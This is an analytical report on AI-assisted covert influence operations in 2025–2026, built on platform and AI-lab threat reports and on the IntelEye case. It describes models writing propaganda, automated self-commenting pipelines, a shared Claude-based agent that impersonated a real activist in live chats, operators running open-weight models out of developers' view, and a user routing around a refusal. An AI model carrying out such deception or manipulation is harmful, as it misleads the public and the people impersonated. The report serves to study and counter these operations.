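The service that used Claude comes closest to the 2026 operations. Its personas stayed consistent and worked on two platforms, and the model responded to what real users had posted. But the service's operator was still involved, and Anthropic reported no sign that the system learned from people's reactions. Meliorator ran on fixed scenarios and worked only on X. The network of repliers varied its wording but stopped after one reply in every conversation.

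Schroeder and colleagues' conditions for a swarm don't specify who opens the accounts, so a person could buy a thousand of them, hand them to agents and still have a swarm. The phrase "every stage" in the officials' September 2026 claim would exclude that operation. But it could include a clumsy campaign in which agents opened the accounts and posted from them without adapting to anyone.

The paper is mainly a forecast, and it tries to distinguish projections from documented trends. It says that one person *could* run thousands of personas and that swarms *may* test millions of variations of a message and spread the ones that work. Its evidence from the present is more modest and includes no swarms. Language models have changed people's deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles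 across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data.

In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency paid people to pose as Americans on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think this shows the limits of human labour, which is costly and slow to adjust, and that AI can help overcome them. The claim about AI is the main point in dispute, and DiResta's 2024 argument that AI had not solved distribution counts against it.

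The forecast's answer to her is that agents could map a community, learn its slang and spend months in it before saying anything political, which would help with distribution as well as production. This is plausible, but it depends on strangers trusting the accounts, and none of the networks of 2024 and 2025 showed that they could win that trust on a large scale.

Coordinated accounts may also become harder to detect. Investigators usually find them because they behave too much alike, and agents that vary their wording and posting hours would look more independent. But variation can also make a network easier to spot, as happened when the bots Alethea studied started to contradict one another.

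### Tests of what the models could do

Goldstein described an experiment on the Lawfare podcast that shows how persuasive a tailored message can be. His team gave a language model information from people's LinkedIn profiles and had it write each person an invitation to present a paper somewhere far away. An AI-generated voice then followed up by phone. Between 70 and 80 percent of recipients clicked through. Goldstein did not say how many people took part, and clicking on a flattering invitation is very different from changing a political opinion. The team also targeted people one at a time, so the experiment could not show whether agents can coordinate.

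Anthropic tested a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, on two influence campaign scenarios and scored it against 70 success criteria. The summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that the model was more capable than its predecessors but still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. On its own, it could not manage personas and networks effectively or coordinate the delivery of content. The fully trained version refused both scenarios from the start, so the findings about the model's abilities presumably come from a version without the same safety training.

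Those results suggest that an effective autonomous campaign is difficult to run, but they don't rule out an ineffective one. Agents could open accounts, fill them with posts and repeat a slogan without human help, yet fail most of the criteria. This matters because security researchers described the campaigns of September 2026 as relatively crude.

Automation was further along in hacking. Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign of autonomous attacks in November 2025, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found that the method had since spread to every class of actor the company investigated. Agents could therefore run most of a hacking operation before anyone reported an influence campaign in which they handled every stage.

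## January to August 2026: what Meta and X found on their platforms

Social media companies have evidence about fake accounts that outsiders lack, such as the devices and internet addresses behind each login. Meta and X both published findings on 27 August 2026, three weeks before the Times article. Meta described about a dozen influence networks in some detail, and X posted a few sentences about one enormous network.

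Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) mostly covers the first half of the year, despite its title. Its chapter on influence operations covers what Meta calls coordinated inauthentic behavior, in which networks of accounts work together under false identities to mislead people. Meta found generative AI in every such network it described, whereas it had previously regarded AI-made content as an occasional tactic of the best-resourced operators.

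That finding covers anything from one generated profile picture to an automated system that produces text, images and video, so it shows little about how much of the work AI did. The table shows what Meta wrote about AI in each of its nine case studies. The follower columns count accounts that followed at least one of a network's Facebook Pages (public profiles for organisations) or Instagram accounts. A dash means Meta gave no figure.

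| Origin and main target | Accounts removed | Use of AI that Meta described | Page followers | Instagram followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain; France and French-speaking Africa | 14 | None specified | 184,200 | 5,400 |
| Israel; eight countries | 1,259 | Automated comments | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Iran; African countries | 34 | Polished graphics | 12,800 | 4,200 |
| Russia; Hungary | 6 | Content for fake news websites | 15,200 | – |
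| Russia; France and other Western countries | 15 | Personas with photos and videos | 200 | 200 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; Europe and the United States | 88 | Articles for fake news websites | – | 500 |
| Russia; Ukraine, Moldova, the Middle East and Africa | 16 | None specified | 64,600 | – |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 111 | Images, and videos with invented characters | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Iran; United States | 35 | Some posts, including memes | – | 79,400 |

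Two of the nine case studies don't mention AI, so for those two, readers must rely on Meta's statement that every network used it. One of those two networks had the most Page followers. Its operators, freelancers who were probably working for Russians, spent about $21,400 on advertising. They ran patriotic ads without political content to avoid Meta's rules on political advertising, then showed political posts to the people who had followed the Pages.

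### From invented faces to "AI as infrastructure"

Meta identified three trends. It calls the first "full-stack synthetic personas", in which AI supplies the photograph, biography, writing and video for one invented person. A Russian network used them to staff a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, supposedly based in Israel. The network cited the institute's purported index of national independence as evidence that some countries were losing their sovereignty to the United States, NATO and the European Union. The institute's "analysts" had AI-generated profile photos, and the same faces appeared as speakers in Instagram videos. The operators also placed papers by made-up authors on real academic hosting sites. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising but had only a few hundred followers.

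The second trend is wider use of AI video, which Meta found in networks linked to Russia and Iran and in influence-for-hire operations. ANO Dialog, an organisation that Moscow's city government founded in 2019, ran a network that promoted the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's parliamentary elections in June. One of the network's personas was Ani, a 25-year-old who supposedly split her time between Berlin and Yerevan. Each persona's face in the videos matched its profile photo, which Meta noted would once have taken a lot of manual work.

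Both trends make personas and content easier to produce, and operators were already using AI for those stages in 2024. In the third trend, which Meta calls "industrialized AI workflows", several networks were experimenting with software that automated the distribution of AI-made content as well as its production. Meta thinks this points to a shift from AI as a writing tool to "AI as infrastructure", meaning AI built into software that makes posts, adjusts them and distributes them "with minimal human intervention per unit of output".

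When The Jerusalem Post quoted that sentence in September, it stopped before "per unit of output", which changed the meaning. An employee who spends all day supervising software that posts 50,000 comments puts almost no work into each comment but still works a full day. Meta's wording supports the claim that AI gave operators speed and scale, but it is weaker support for the claim that people did little once the system was running.

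### The Israeli network and its automated comments

Meta's main example of an automated workflow is an influence-for-hire network that it traced to individuals in Israel. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. The network also operated on TikTok, X and its own websites. Meta thinks the network worked for several clients, but doesn't name them or the company behind it.

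The network's main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations, political activists and civic groups. Clusters of cruder automated accounts commented on the main accounts' posts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

The commenting software used an AI company's API, which lets one program send requests to another without anyone typing into a chat window. Presumably, the software sent the model a post from a main account, received a relevant comment, and published it from one of the fake accounts. The comments were meant to make the post look popular so that Instagram or Facebook would show it to more people.

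Before France's 2026 municipal elections, the network used brands it had created to criticise candidates and warn of the "Islamization" of the country. It also ran anti-immigrant and anti-Muslim campaigns in Britain and Australia, criticised the governments of Iran and Angola, and published partisan material in Togo and Gabon. A small cluster of bots took part in the New York mayoral campaign by posting in local Facebook groups and commenting on Facebook.

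STOIC, the Israeli firm that Meta caught in 2024, had also used a language model to write comments for its accounts to leave under one another's posts. About 2,000 accounts followed STOIC on Instagram, while about 248,000 followed the 2026 network, which spent only about $100 on ads. Meta doesn't say how many of those followers were real people. The network's own accounts could make up only a tiny share of them, but it could have bought other followers.

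The automation is clearer here than in any case OpenAI reported in May 2024, but a script that calls a model could have done this work without an agent. Commenting on one's own posts is easier than what Claude did for the influence-for-hire service in 2025, when it read strangers' posts and decided whether to respond. Meta does not describe AI as having chosen the targets, created the brands or set the political line for each country. The API suggests that the model was hosted, in which case its developer could have cut the operators off. Meta does not name the developer or say whether it acted.

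### The Iranian network aimed at Americans

Meta gives only two paragraphs to the Iranian network that closely resembles the one in the Times article. The network had four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Its operators posed as activists, students and graphic designers living in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. They connected only through proxy or hosting services in the United States and Canada, which made their traffic look North American.

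The personas ran meme accounts about American civic life, and people mainly followed these accounts. Some of the memes were AI-generated. The posts included anti-Republican views and messages about immigration and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. To widen their audience, the operators tagged real journalists and politicians, and sent direct messages to prominent politicians and news outlets proposing to make content together. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of these approaches succeeded. Meta found the network through an internal investigation and shared information about it with US law enforcement.

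Axios wrote that the tactics "aren't especially novel" and found the size of the following and the breadth of engagement more notable. Meta rated the network's reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". That would still be more engagement than Storm-2035, a 2024 Iranian operation, received. Most of its posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

Nothing Meta describes would require an agent. A small office could run 35 accounts by hand, and Meta mentions no automated posting or commenting by this network. Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, it calls the Israeli network's commenting accounts automated, and it noticed "scripting signals" in the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria, where different accounts published identical messages in quick succession.

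The network may have used AI agents even though Meta didn't mention them. An agent that works through an ordinary app or browser may look much like a person to the platform, and Meta may have left details out. US officials may also have had evidence from other sources, including the operators' own computers. But Meta's report alone gave no reason to think that this network was run differently from earlier Iranian ones.

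### Meta's two cautions

Meta expects AI agents to bring a "qualitative shift", but wrote in August that it had not yet seen threat actors use them "extensively at scale". It added that human, technical and organisational bottlenecks still limited the full automation of hostile operations.

The remark about agents comes from a chapter on security and covers hackers and scammers as well as propagandists. It does not rule out small trials, so it does not contradict what US officials told the Times in September. It also does not rule out that agents ran a network Meta removed without learning what software was behind it. But if Meta had known that agents were running one of the nine networks from start to finish, this would have been the natural place to mention it.

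Other parts of the report suggest why an operator might not automate every stage. An operator who can buy accounts in bulk gains little by having an agent open them one at a time. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to keep until they were old enough to look genuine. Meta discusses them as part of the fraud business, where some groups now specialise in creating accounts and others in using them. Propagandists can buy from similar suppliers, and the network in France and Spain appears to have got some of its profiles from account farms.

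People also seem to have done much of the organising. In the Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan, different operators used different devices for each media brand, so that the discovery of one would not expose the rest. Doppelganger, the Russian operation known for imitating news sites, stopped for more than a month from late January and returned in March with ads aimed at Hungary, which had an election coming. The simpler explanation is that a manager planned this change around the election, though software could also have made it.

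Meta also wrote that it had identified the year's networks through their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which operators find hard to hide completely even with AI. For example, a language model could give a different voice to each of forty accounts supporting Marcy Dolan, the invented receptionist in Phoenix. But if all forty logged in from the same few IP addresses and commented within a minute of her posts, the quality of the writing would make little difference to detection.

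This is a good reason to doubt that fluent text alone will let influence operations evade the platforms. It is weaker evidence that detection works well overall, because Meta can count only the networks it caught. Meta found the Burke Institute network after reviewing information from OpenAI, and the Israeli network had gained its large following before Meta removed it. Meta expects that the defenders' advantage will probably not last indefinitely, and that scale and speed of adaptation may come to matter more than content quality.

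### X's bot farm of 200,000 accounts

Meta's March report covered Chinese operations, but none of the networks in its August report came from China, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). X's announcement concerned only China. X had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, according to the statement quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. About 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid. Some posts included AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

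X did not name any accounts or an operator, and it did not publish its evidence of a link to China or any measure of the accounts' audience. It also didn't explain what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. It was unclear whether X had just removed anything. Its statement said only that, in general, X suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, and Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) could not establish what X would do about these accounts. A headline in TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* said the accounts were posting "to thousands of followers", but X's statement doesn't support that figure.

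Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who had co-written the 2024 study of the network that only replied, searched for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag from X's screenshots, in a Clemson database that keeps posts from suspended accounts. The search returned 90 posts, all from January 2026. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had no engagement. TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* reports that Linvill told Business Insider "no real humans" had seen the posts about data centres.

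A search for one hashtag would miss accounts that never used it, so some of the 200 could have done better. But Linvill's result suggests X had stopped at least part of the campaign seven months before announcing it.

The best clue to who ran the accounts came from OpenAI. At least two of the images that X published had already appeared in an OpenAI report in June, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026), and Linvill considered the two cases clearly connected. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) traces its case, "Data Center Bandwagon", to a network in China whose operators used ChatGPT. If Linvill is right, people prompted ChatGPT for at least some of the material that these accounts posted. This tells us little about the software that ran the accounts. X did not mention agents, and "bot farm" could describe anything from simple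 scripts to agents.

X released no data with its August announcement, though doing so could have let outsiders investigate further. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta describes the announcement as X's first public takedown in years. In October 2022, when X was still called Twitter, it gave researchers six sets of posts from Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the US midterm elections. DiResta's team at Stanford was among those who analysed them, and she recalls that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets had no likes.

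DiResta says login patterns and device information may convince a platform that a network operates from China, but they do not always show who runs it, whether the government directs it or what its purpose is. She has a stake in the argument because she helped lead the kind of research whose loss she regrets, but anyone can check that X released no data.

X also had a stake in the issue, because its owner, Elon Musk, has AI businesses that depend on data centres. Opposition to data centres was already widespread. In a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, 61 percent of Americans opposed new ones in their area. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, told reporters that every report he had seen of Chinese propaganda on the subject came from a technology company with a "vested interest" in building data centres. X's finding could still be true,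 but its stake is a reason to want more evidence than it supplied.

### TikTok's counts and what they leave out

NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that studies manipulation on social media, compared major platforms and found that X had released no enforcement updates during the period it examined, while TikTok had published detailed information on covert operations.

TikTok's largest numbers cover fake accounts of all kinds. Its US business removed 14.6 million of them between April and June 2026 and blocked the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts (Hutchinson, 2026, *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*). Worldwide, TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of the year, or about 960,000 a day, according to the Russian-language security site SecurityLab (*Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль*, 2026). TikTok calls these accounts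 fake, not automated, and people run some of them by hand. Most may be ordinary spam, so it is unclear from the totals whether political operators have begun to use agents.

TikTok's separate reports on influence operations are more useful because they list each network's origin, size, following and tactics. One network in Kazakhstan had only six accounts but nearly 493,000 followers, because its operators took over popular pages and used them to criticise US foreign policy. SecurityLab points out that these reports don't make clear how many people saw a network's posts before TikTok removed it, or how long it went undetected.

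In July, TikTok also announced that it would test ways to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). Outside researchers had already found a political example. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts that appeared to work together to spread AI-generated attacks on Moldova's president and ruling party. The accounts urged people to join protests on 25 March, which never took place. Either AI agents or a few people in a group chat could have coordinated 25 accounts.

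Google's notices about YouTube are shorter. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) records the removal of 2,254 channels linked to China that posted in Chinese and English about Chinese and US foreign affairs. The entry describes the activity as consistent with Google's earlier findings but doesn't explain how the operators ran the channels.

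## December 2025 to August 2026: what OpenAI and Anthropic found among their users

Unlike Meta and X, OpenAI and Anthropic could read what operators asked their models to do, sometimes before anything appeared online. Between February and September 2026, the two companies described 16 cases of influence operators using their models.

Most operators still used a chatbot to write, as they had in 2024, though some now also used it for much of their office work. A few had software that produced and published material with little supervision, and one group had a working agent, but AI did not run any of these operations from end to end.

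Nine of the cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in the same month as the Times article. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had found, so they probably make operators look more advanced than most were. The table's last column gives Anthropic's rating on the six-category Breakout Scale.

| Operator | Audience | Claude's part | Who or what drove the work | Category |
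|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker in Bangui | Central African Republic | Writing, managing staff | A person who supplied topics and talking points | 4 |
| LKM Company, France | Six continents | Writing | Software that produced articles in a fixed format | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey | Malaysia | Writing, building software to run and track accounts | People using dashboards | 2 |
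| Four users producing Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's viewers | Writing | Individual staff and contractors | Not given |
| Three users tied to Iranian state institutions | Iran and abroad | Planning, personas, writing | Officials and activists | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh | Writing | Scripts | 3 |
| Network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group | Iranians at home and abroad | Every stage except getting accounts and, apparently, adjusting | A shared agent, with people approving content | 2 |
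| One person in Kenya | Kenya | Writing | A person asking for 50 posts at a time | 1 |
| One user linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | European politicians, the United Nations and social media users | Writing, profiling targets | A person with standing instructions | 3 |

Claude wrote something in all nine cases. Anthropic doesn't describe any case in which Claude changed a campaign's direction on its own or obtained the fake accounts.

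### Propaganda offices with a chatbot

The three Iranian users worked within or for separate state propaganda bodies, including one under the culture ministry and another that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. They used Claude to draft doctrine manuals, campaign plans, sets of personas, databases of targets and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. They also had it turn government intelligence bulletins into material in six languages and write messages in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesman.

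People did much of the remaining work. The Mashhad group had a "content factory" in which dozens of activists repackaged reports from the security services, and it paid to promote the results on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic based its Category Three rating on content it saw on several platforms, including channels on the Iranian messaging app Eitaa that already sided with the Guards. That is weak evidence that the content reached foreigners or doubters. These users connected to an American chatbot through VPNs and used it largely for planning and paperwork, though other Iranian teams may have been using agents in these months.

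A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polling data and opposition politicians' posts into articles in Russian. The articles appeared on the outlet's Telegram channel and on the website of RIA Novosti, a state news agency. Other outlets repeated them, which made the stories look independently confirmed. Some of the material made false claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. The one Telegram post that Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views. Another user wrote screen captions and voiceover scripts for a Russian state broadcaster, and at least one piece aired.

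The widest reach also came through a traditional broadcaster. The Russian speaker in Bangui used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station Russia's Wagner Group set up in 2017. Claude also wrote employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and drew up criteria for scoring the staff's articles. The operators scored the articles themselves, then asked Claude whom to keep and whom to fire. AI helped manage the human propagandists rather than replace them. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

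The UAE-linked user gave Claude permanent instructions for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and Claude followed them across hundreds of sessions. It profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's account of the testimony is inconsistent. Its summary of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but the case study says the company could not confirm whether any of it reached its intended audience.

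The Kenyan case is closest to the chatbot use of 2024. One person supplied the message and hashtags, and Claude wrote 50 tweets praising the energy minister. The person also used the same template to advertise shops.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. A contractor in Pakistan asked ChatGPT to help carry out instructions for every fake account to post 20 times a day and for staff to send daily progress reports. In another case, a user who was probably in Russia pasted in a manager's edits to articles about African politics. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist.

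In a third case, linked to the Russian media network Rybar, one user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed, from an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least viewed, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. The same model wrote both, so the difference probably came from the accounts.

### The International Burke Institute

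The Burke Institute, the fake think tank whose Facebook and Instagram accounts Meta removed, stole most of its scholarship rather than generating it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. An article on migration had come from the Migration Policy Institute in Washington, but the site credited it to an Australian professor of food science.

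OpenAI's models did not write the articles or country reports on the institute's website. Some of the text seems to be a machine translation from a Slavic language. For example, one article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light.

The operators, who very likely worked from Russia, used ChatGPT mainly for publicity. It wrote posts promoting the institute's articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. It also wrote replies to real Substack users, typically asking them to follow the institute. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and told the model to remove any sign that the author was Russian. One operator also generated German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly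 asked for Russian summaries of their activity.

The institute also relied on real people's reputations, usually without their knowledge. *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026) reported that Radim Polčák, a vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, learned he was listed as one of its experts when a journalist contacted him. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed. A few people in Israel also seem to have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank and that other people's use of its work does not prove coordination.

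Most of the promotional posts had few views, but the associated Telegram channels had roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thought the infrastructure was more notable than the reach. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, she wrote that AI was "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" such operations. US intelligence agencies had said almost the same in 2024. The summary above her article states that the operators used ChatGPT to build the institute, but OpenAI found that they had built it by other means and used ChatGPT to advertise it.

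This division of labour seems to have continued after the Times article, at a second false research centre. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that planted articles under false names. The Russians hired local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published was these researchers' own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

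### Software that wrote and published

Three of the operations in Anthropic's report had automated much more than writing. In one of them, LKM Company, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites, each paired with an account on X. More than 250 other accounts commented on the material. Claude rewrote real news stories with a political slant, sometimes giving the same story opposite slants for different audiences. It returned every article in a fixed format so that software could publish it without editing. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most of which drew little visible response. Publishing so quickly made the sites easier to spot. On one day in September 2025, they published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

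The Bangladeshi operation needed even less labour. One person in a rural district used 29 Claude accounts to support the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. A program prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented news stories and 15 descriptions of accompanying images. Other software turned the output into videos, and a script scheduled them on YouTube at least a month ahead. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches.

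Anthropic fairly calls this operation semi-autonomous, but it was a fixed script that called a model, not the kind of agent the officials meant. Videos that waited a month for publication couldn't respond to the previous day's news or to viewers' questions. Anthropic rated the operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but it found no evidence that they had spread beyond those channels.

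BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, sold a platform that covered more of a campaign. The platform had about 1,000 fake X accounts, a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, and census and electoral data for all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build dashboards for running the accounts. They also used Claude to rewrite news and produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. A user could set how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister.

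Anthropic describes this platform as "spanning the full influence-operations chain", but it was not fully automated, because people chose the targets and set the numbers. Anthropic also writes that the operators used Claude to "engineer and run" the account network, though most of the details it gives are about engineering. Claude did work that would once have needed a team of programmers, and ordinary software could then do much of the posting. The dashboards recorded millions of views and likes, but Anthropic could not verify those figures and found no sign that the campaign had reached real communities.

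### A shared agent that posed as a real man

The clearest example of agent use was a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition movement. Its members shared an agent called Viktor, which ran on Claude. Viktor stored approved sources, banned words and rules for managing accounts in long-term memory files, so it could keep producing content without a person directing each session.

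The operators had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and told it that it was now him. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. The network that replied to strangers during the 2024 US election stopped after a single comment, whereas this agent could keep a conversation going. The contacts also already knew the man it was imitating, which gave it an advantage over an invented persona such as Marcy Dolan.

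The operators also used Claude to collect posts from more than 500 social media channels and to group people inside Iran by age, city, politics and arrest history. They used it to run Instagram accounts through an automated system that coordinated posting times and adapted content to different audiences. Anthropic writes that Claude supported "all phases" of the operation.

Many people were still involved. A committee approved content, and correctors passed drafts to managers. At least four of the people running the campaign worked for media outlets of the MEK's political wing. Anthropic does not say whether anyone checked the agent's replies to the activist's contacts before they went out. It rated the operation Category Two and could not determine how many real people had engaged with the accounts.

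This case weakens any broad claim that agents were new to influence operations in September 2026. It does not contradict the officials' narrower claim, because people remained closely involved and the operation used a hosted American model.

### Chinese operators and the models they ran themselves

The Chinese cases matter most for the officials' claim about open-weight models. The network behind the posts about data centres was probably a social media team at a private technology company that worked for provincial governments, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The team asked ChatGPT for comments and cartoons and, like operators in other cases, for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. A second Chinese group in the same report mostly asked for short comments and cartoons attacking US tariffs.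 Both campaigns were rated Category One.

OpenAI saw part of a much larger effort through the requests of a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025, this person asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. Later that month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several sites, along with YouTube videos that had at most four views.

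Other status reports described 300 operators in one province, similar teams elsewhere, and thousands of accounts. The teams had tried Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, on their own computers, where the models' developers could not watch them. OpenAI could not confirm this, and officials writing for their superiors may exaggerate. But the reports also included the unflattering figure that fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

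If the reports are accurate, Chinese security services were using open-weight models for influence work by late 2025, well before the campaigns in the Times article. They used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, but still employed hundreds of people to run the operations.

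## IntelEye: the one campaign whose operator has spoken

Maor Sellek, one of IntelEye's founders, described some of its work to The New York Times. He said the Tel Aviv company bought social media accounts and put AI agents in control of them. Outsiders usually have to work out such details from a network's accounts or from the records of the company whose model it used. Sellek called the work research, but US officials counted it among the four influence campaigns.

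According to Al-Monitor (2026), the agents commented on Israeli politics ahead of the 27 October 2026 election, in which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu faced a tight contest. Some of their posts supported him and others opposed him.

### Two descriptions of the same accounts

| | The Times' account, as other outlets relay it | Sellek's account |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To manipulate political debate before the election | Defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models and how to detect it |
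| Model | DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model | DeepSeek |
| Accounts | About 1,000 | 10,000 bought, about 1,000 of them working |
| Success | "Relatively crude" (said of all four campaigns together) | Not very successful |

IntelEye and the US officials agree on most details of the campaign. The Israeli news site Walla reported that IntelEye confirmed using DeepSeek, and both sides put the number of working accounts at about 1,000. They disagree about the campaign's purpose, which is the hardest part for anyone else to check. Anadolu Ajansı's *Çin, İran ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla sosyal medyada etki kampanyaları yürüttüğü* reports that the officials asked the Times not to name them. Nobody can therefore ask them how they judged the company's intentions.

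Sellek has an obvious interest in calling the work defensive and saying it achieved little. His statement that IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts is more credible because it reflects badly on the company. Large platforms forbid buying and selling accounts, and he could have left the number out.

The Jerusalem Post quotes Sellek as saying that IntelEye wanted to understand how "models with insufficient safeguards" could be misused. That wording suggests DeepSeek's safeguards were weak to begin with, whereas Edelson, the ynet reporter, wrote that the operators had removed them. Both could be true if Sellek meant a version his own staff had altered. In the quoted remarks, he also didn't say whether IntelEye ran DeepSeek on its own computers or used DeepSeek's hosted service, where it could have been cut off.

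### Ten thousand accounts, one thousand of them working

IntelEye says its agents took over accounts it had already bought, so at least the first stage, getting the accounts, was not the agents' work. Sellek's 1,000 working accounts all came from the purchase, and the Times reported about the same number, so the agents probably opened few, if any, themselves.

IntelEye's purchase of its accounts is easy to miss in the coverage. The Jerusalem Post first reports that hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on their own, and mentions the purchase only near the end. Edelson also describes bots that open their own profiles, under a subheading stating that the Tel Aviv company used agents to take over a thousand accounts. That description may fit the Iranian or Chinese campaign, but it doesn't fit IntelEye's, the only one whose operator has explained where the accounts came from.

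The seller may still have used its own software to create the accounts, since sellers often produce them in bulk. Bought accounts can also come with names, photographs and old posts. It is unclear whether IntelEye's agents invented personas or used the details that came with the accounts.

Sellek said that only about one in ten of the accounts was operational, but the quoted remarks don't explain what happened to the other 9,000. The seller may have delivered accounts that never worked, the platforms may have blocked them when the agents logged in, or IntelEye may not have started using them. If the platforms blocked them, their defences stopped most of the project before it began, but if the seller cheated, the figure shows only that IntelEye bought bad accounts. The platforms could tell which happened, because they can see when each account was created, who logged in to it and when it was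 blocked.

A thousand working accounts is still far more than Meta removed from the Iranian network aimed at Americans. The Israeli influence-for-hire network in Meta's August report was about the same size, but size alone is no reason to think the network was IntelEye's, and Meta did not describe a campaign about Israeli politics.

The agents used the accounts to leave comments that would boost engagement with posts. A script that calls a language model could have done the same, so Sellek's statement that agents controlled the accounts is valuable evidence. But companies use the word "agent" loosely, and he might have meant something simpler.

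It is unclear whose posts the agents were boosting. If the posts belonged to real politicians, the comments could have made those politicians look more popular than they were. But if IntelEye wrote the posts itself to see how the platforms would respond, far fewer voters would have had reason to notice.

### A company that unmasks anonymous users

IntelEye was founded in 2023 and has seven employees, according to *INTELEYE LTD*, its entry in the company directory of the Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency. The entry lists Sellek as both chief executive and chief technology officer and places the company at the research and development stage. Its intended customers are governments, businesses and other organisations working in fields that include counterterrorism, law enforcement, fraud prevention, market research and "de-anonymization" (finding out who is behind an anonymous account).

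That business gives IntelEye a plausible reason to study fake accounts and to own some, because investigators often use false identities to enter online groups that would not otherwise admit them. The company could do both without commenting on an election.

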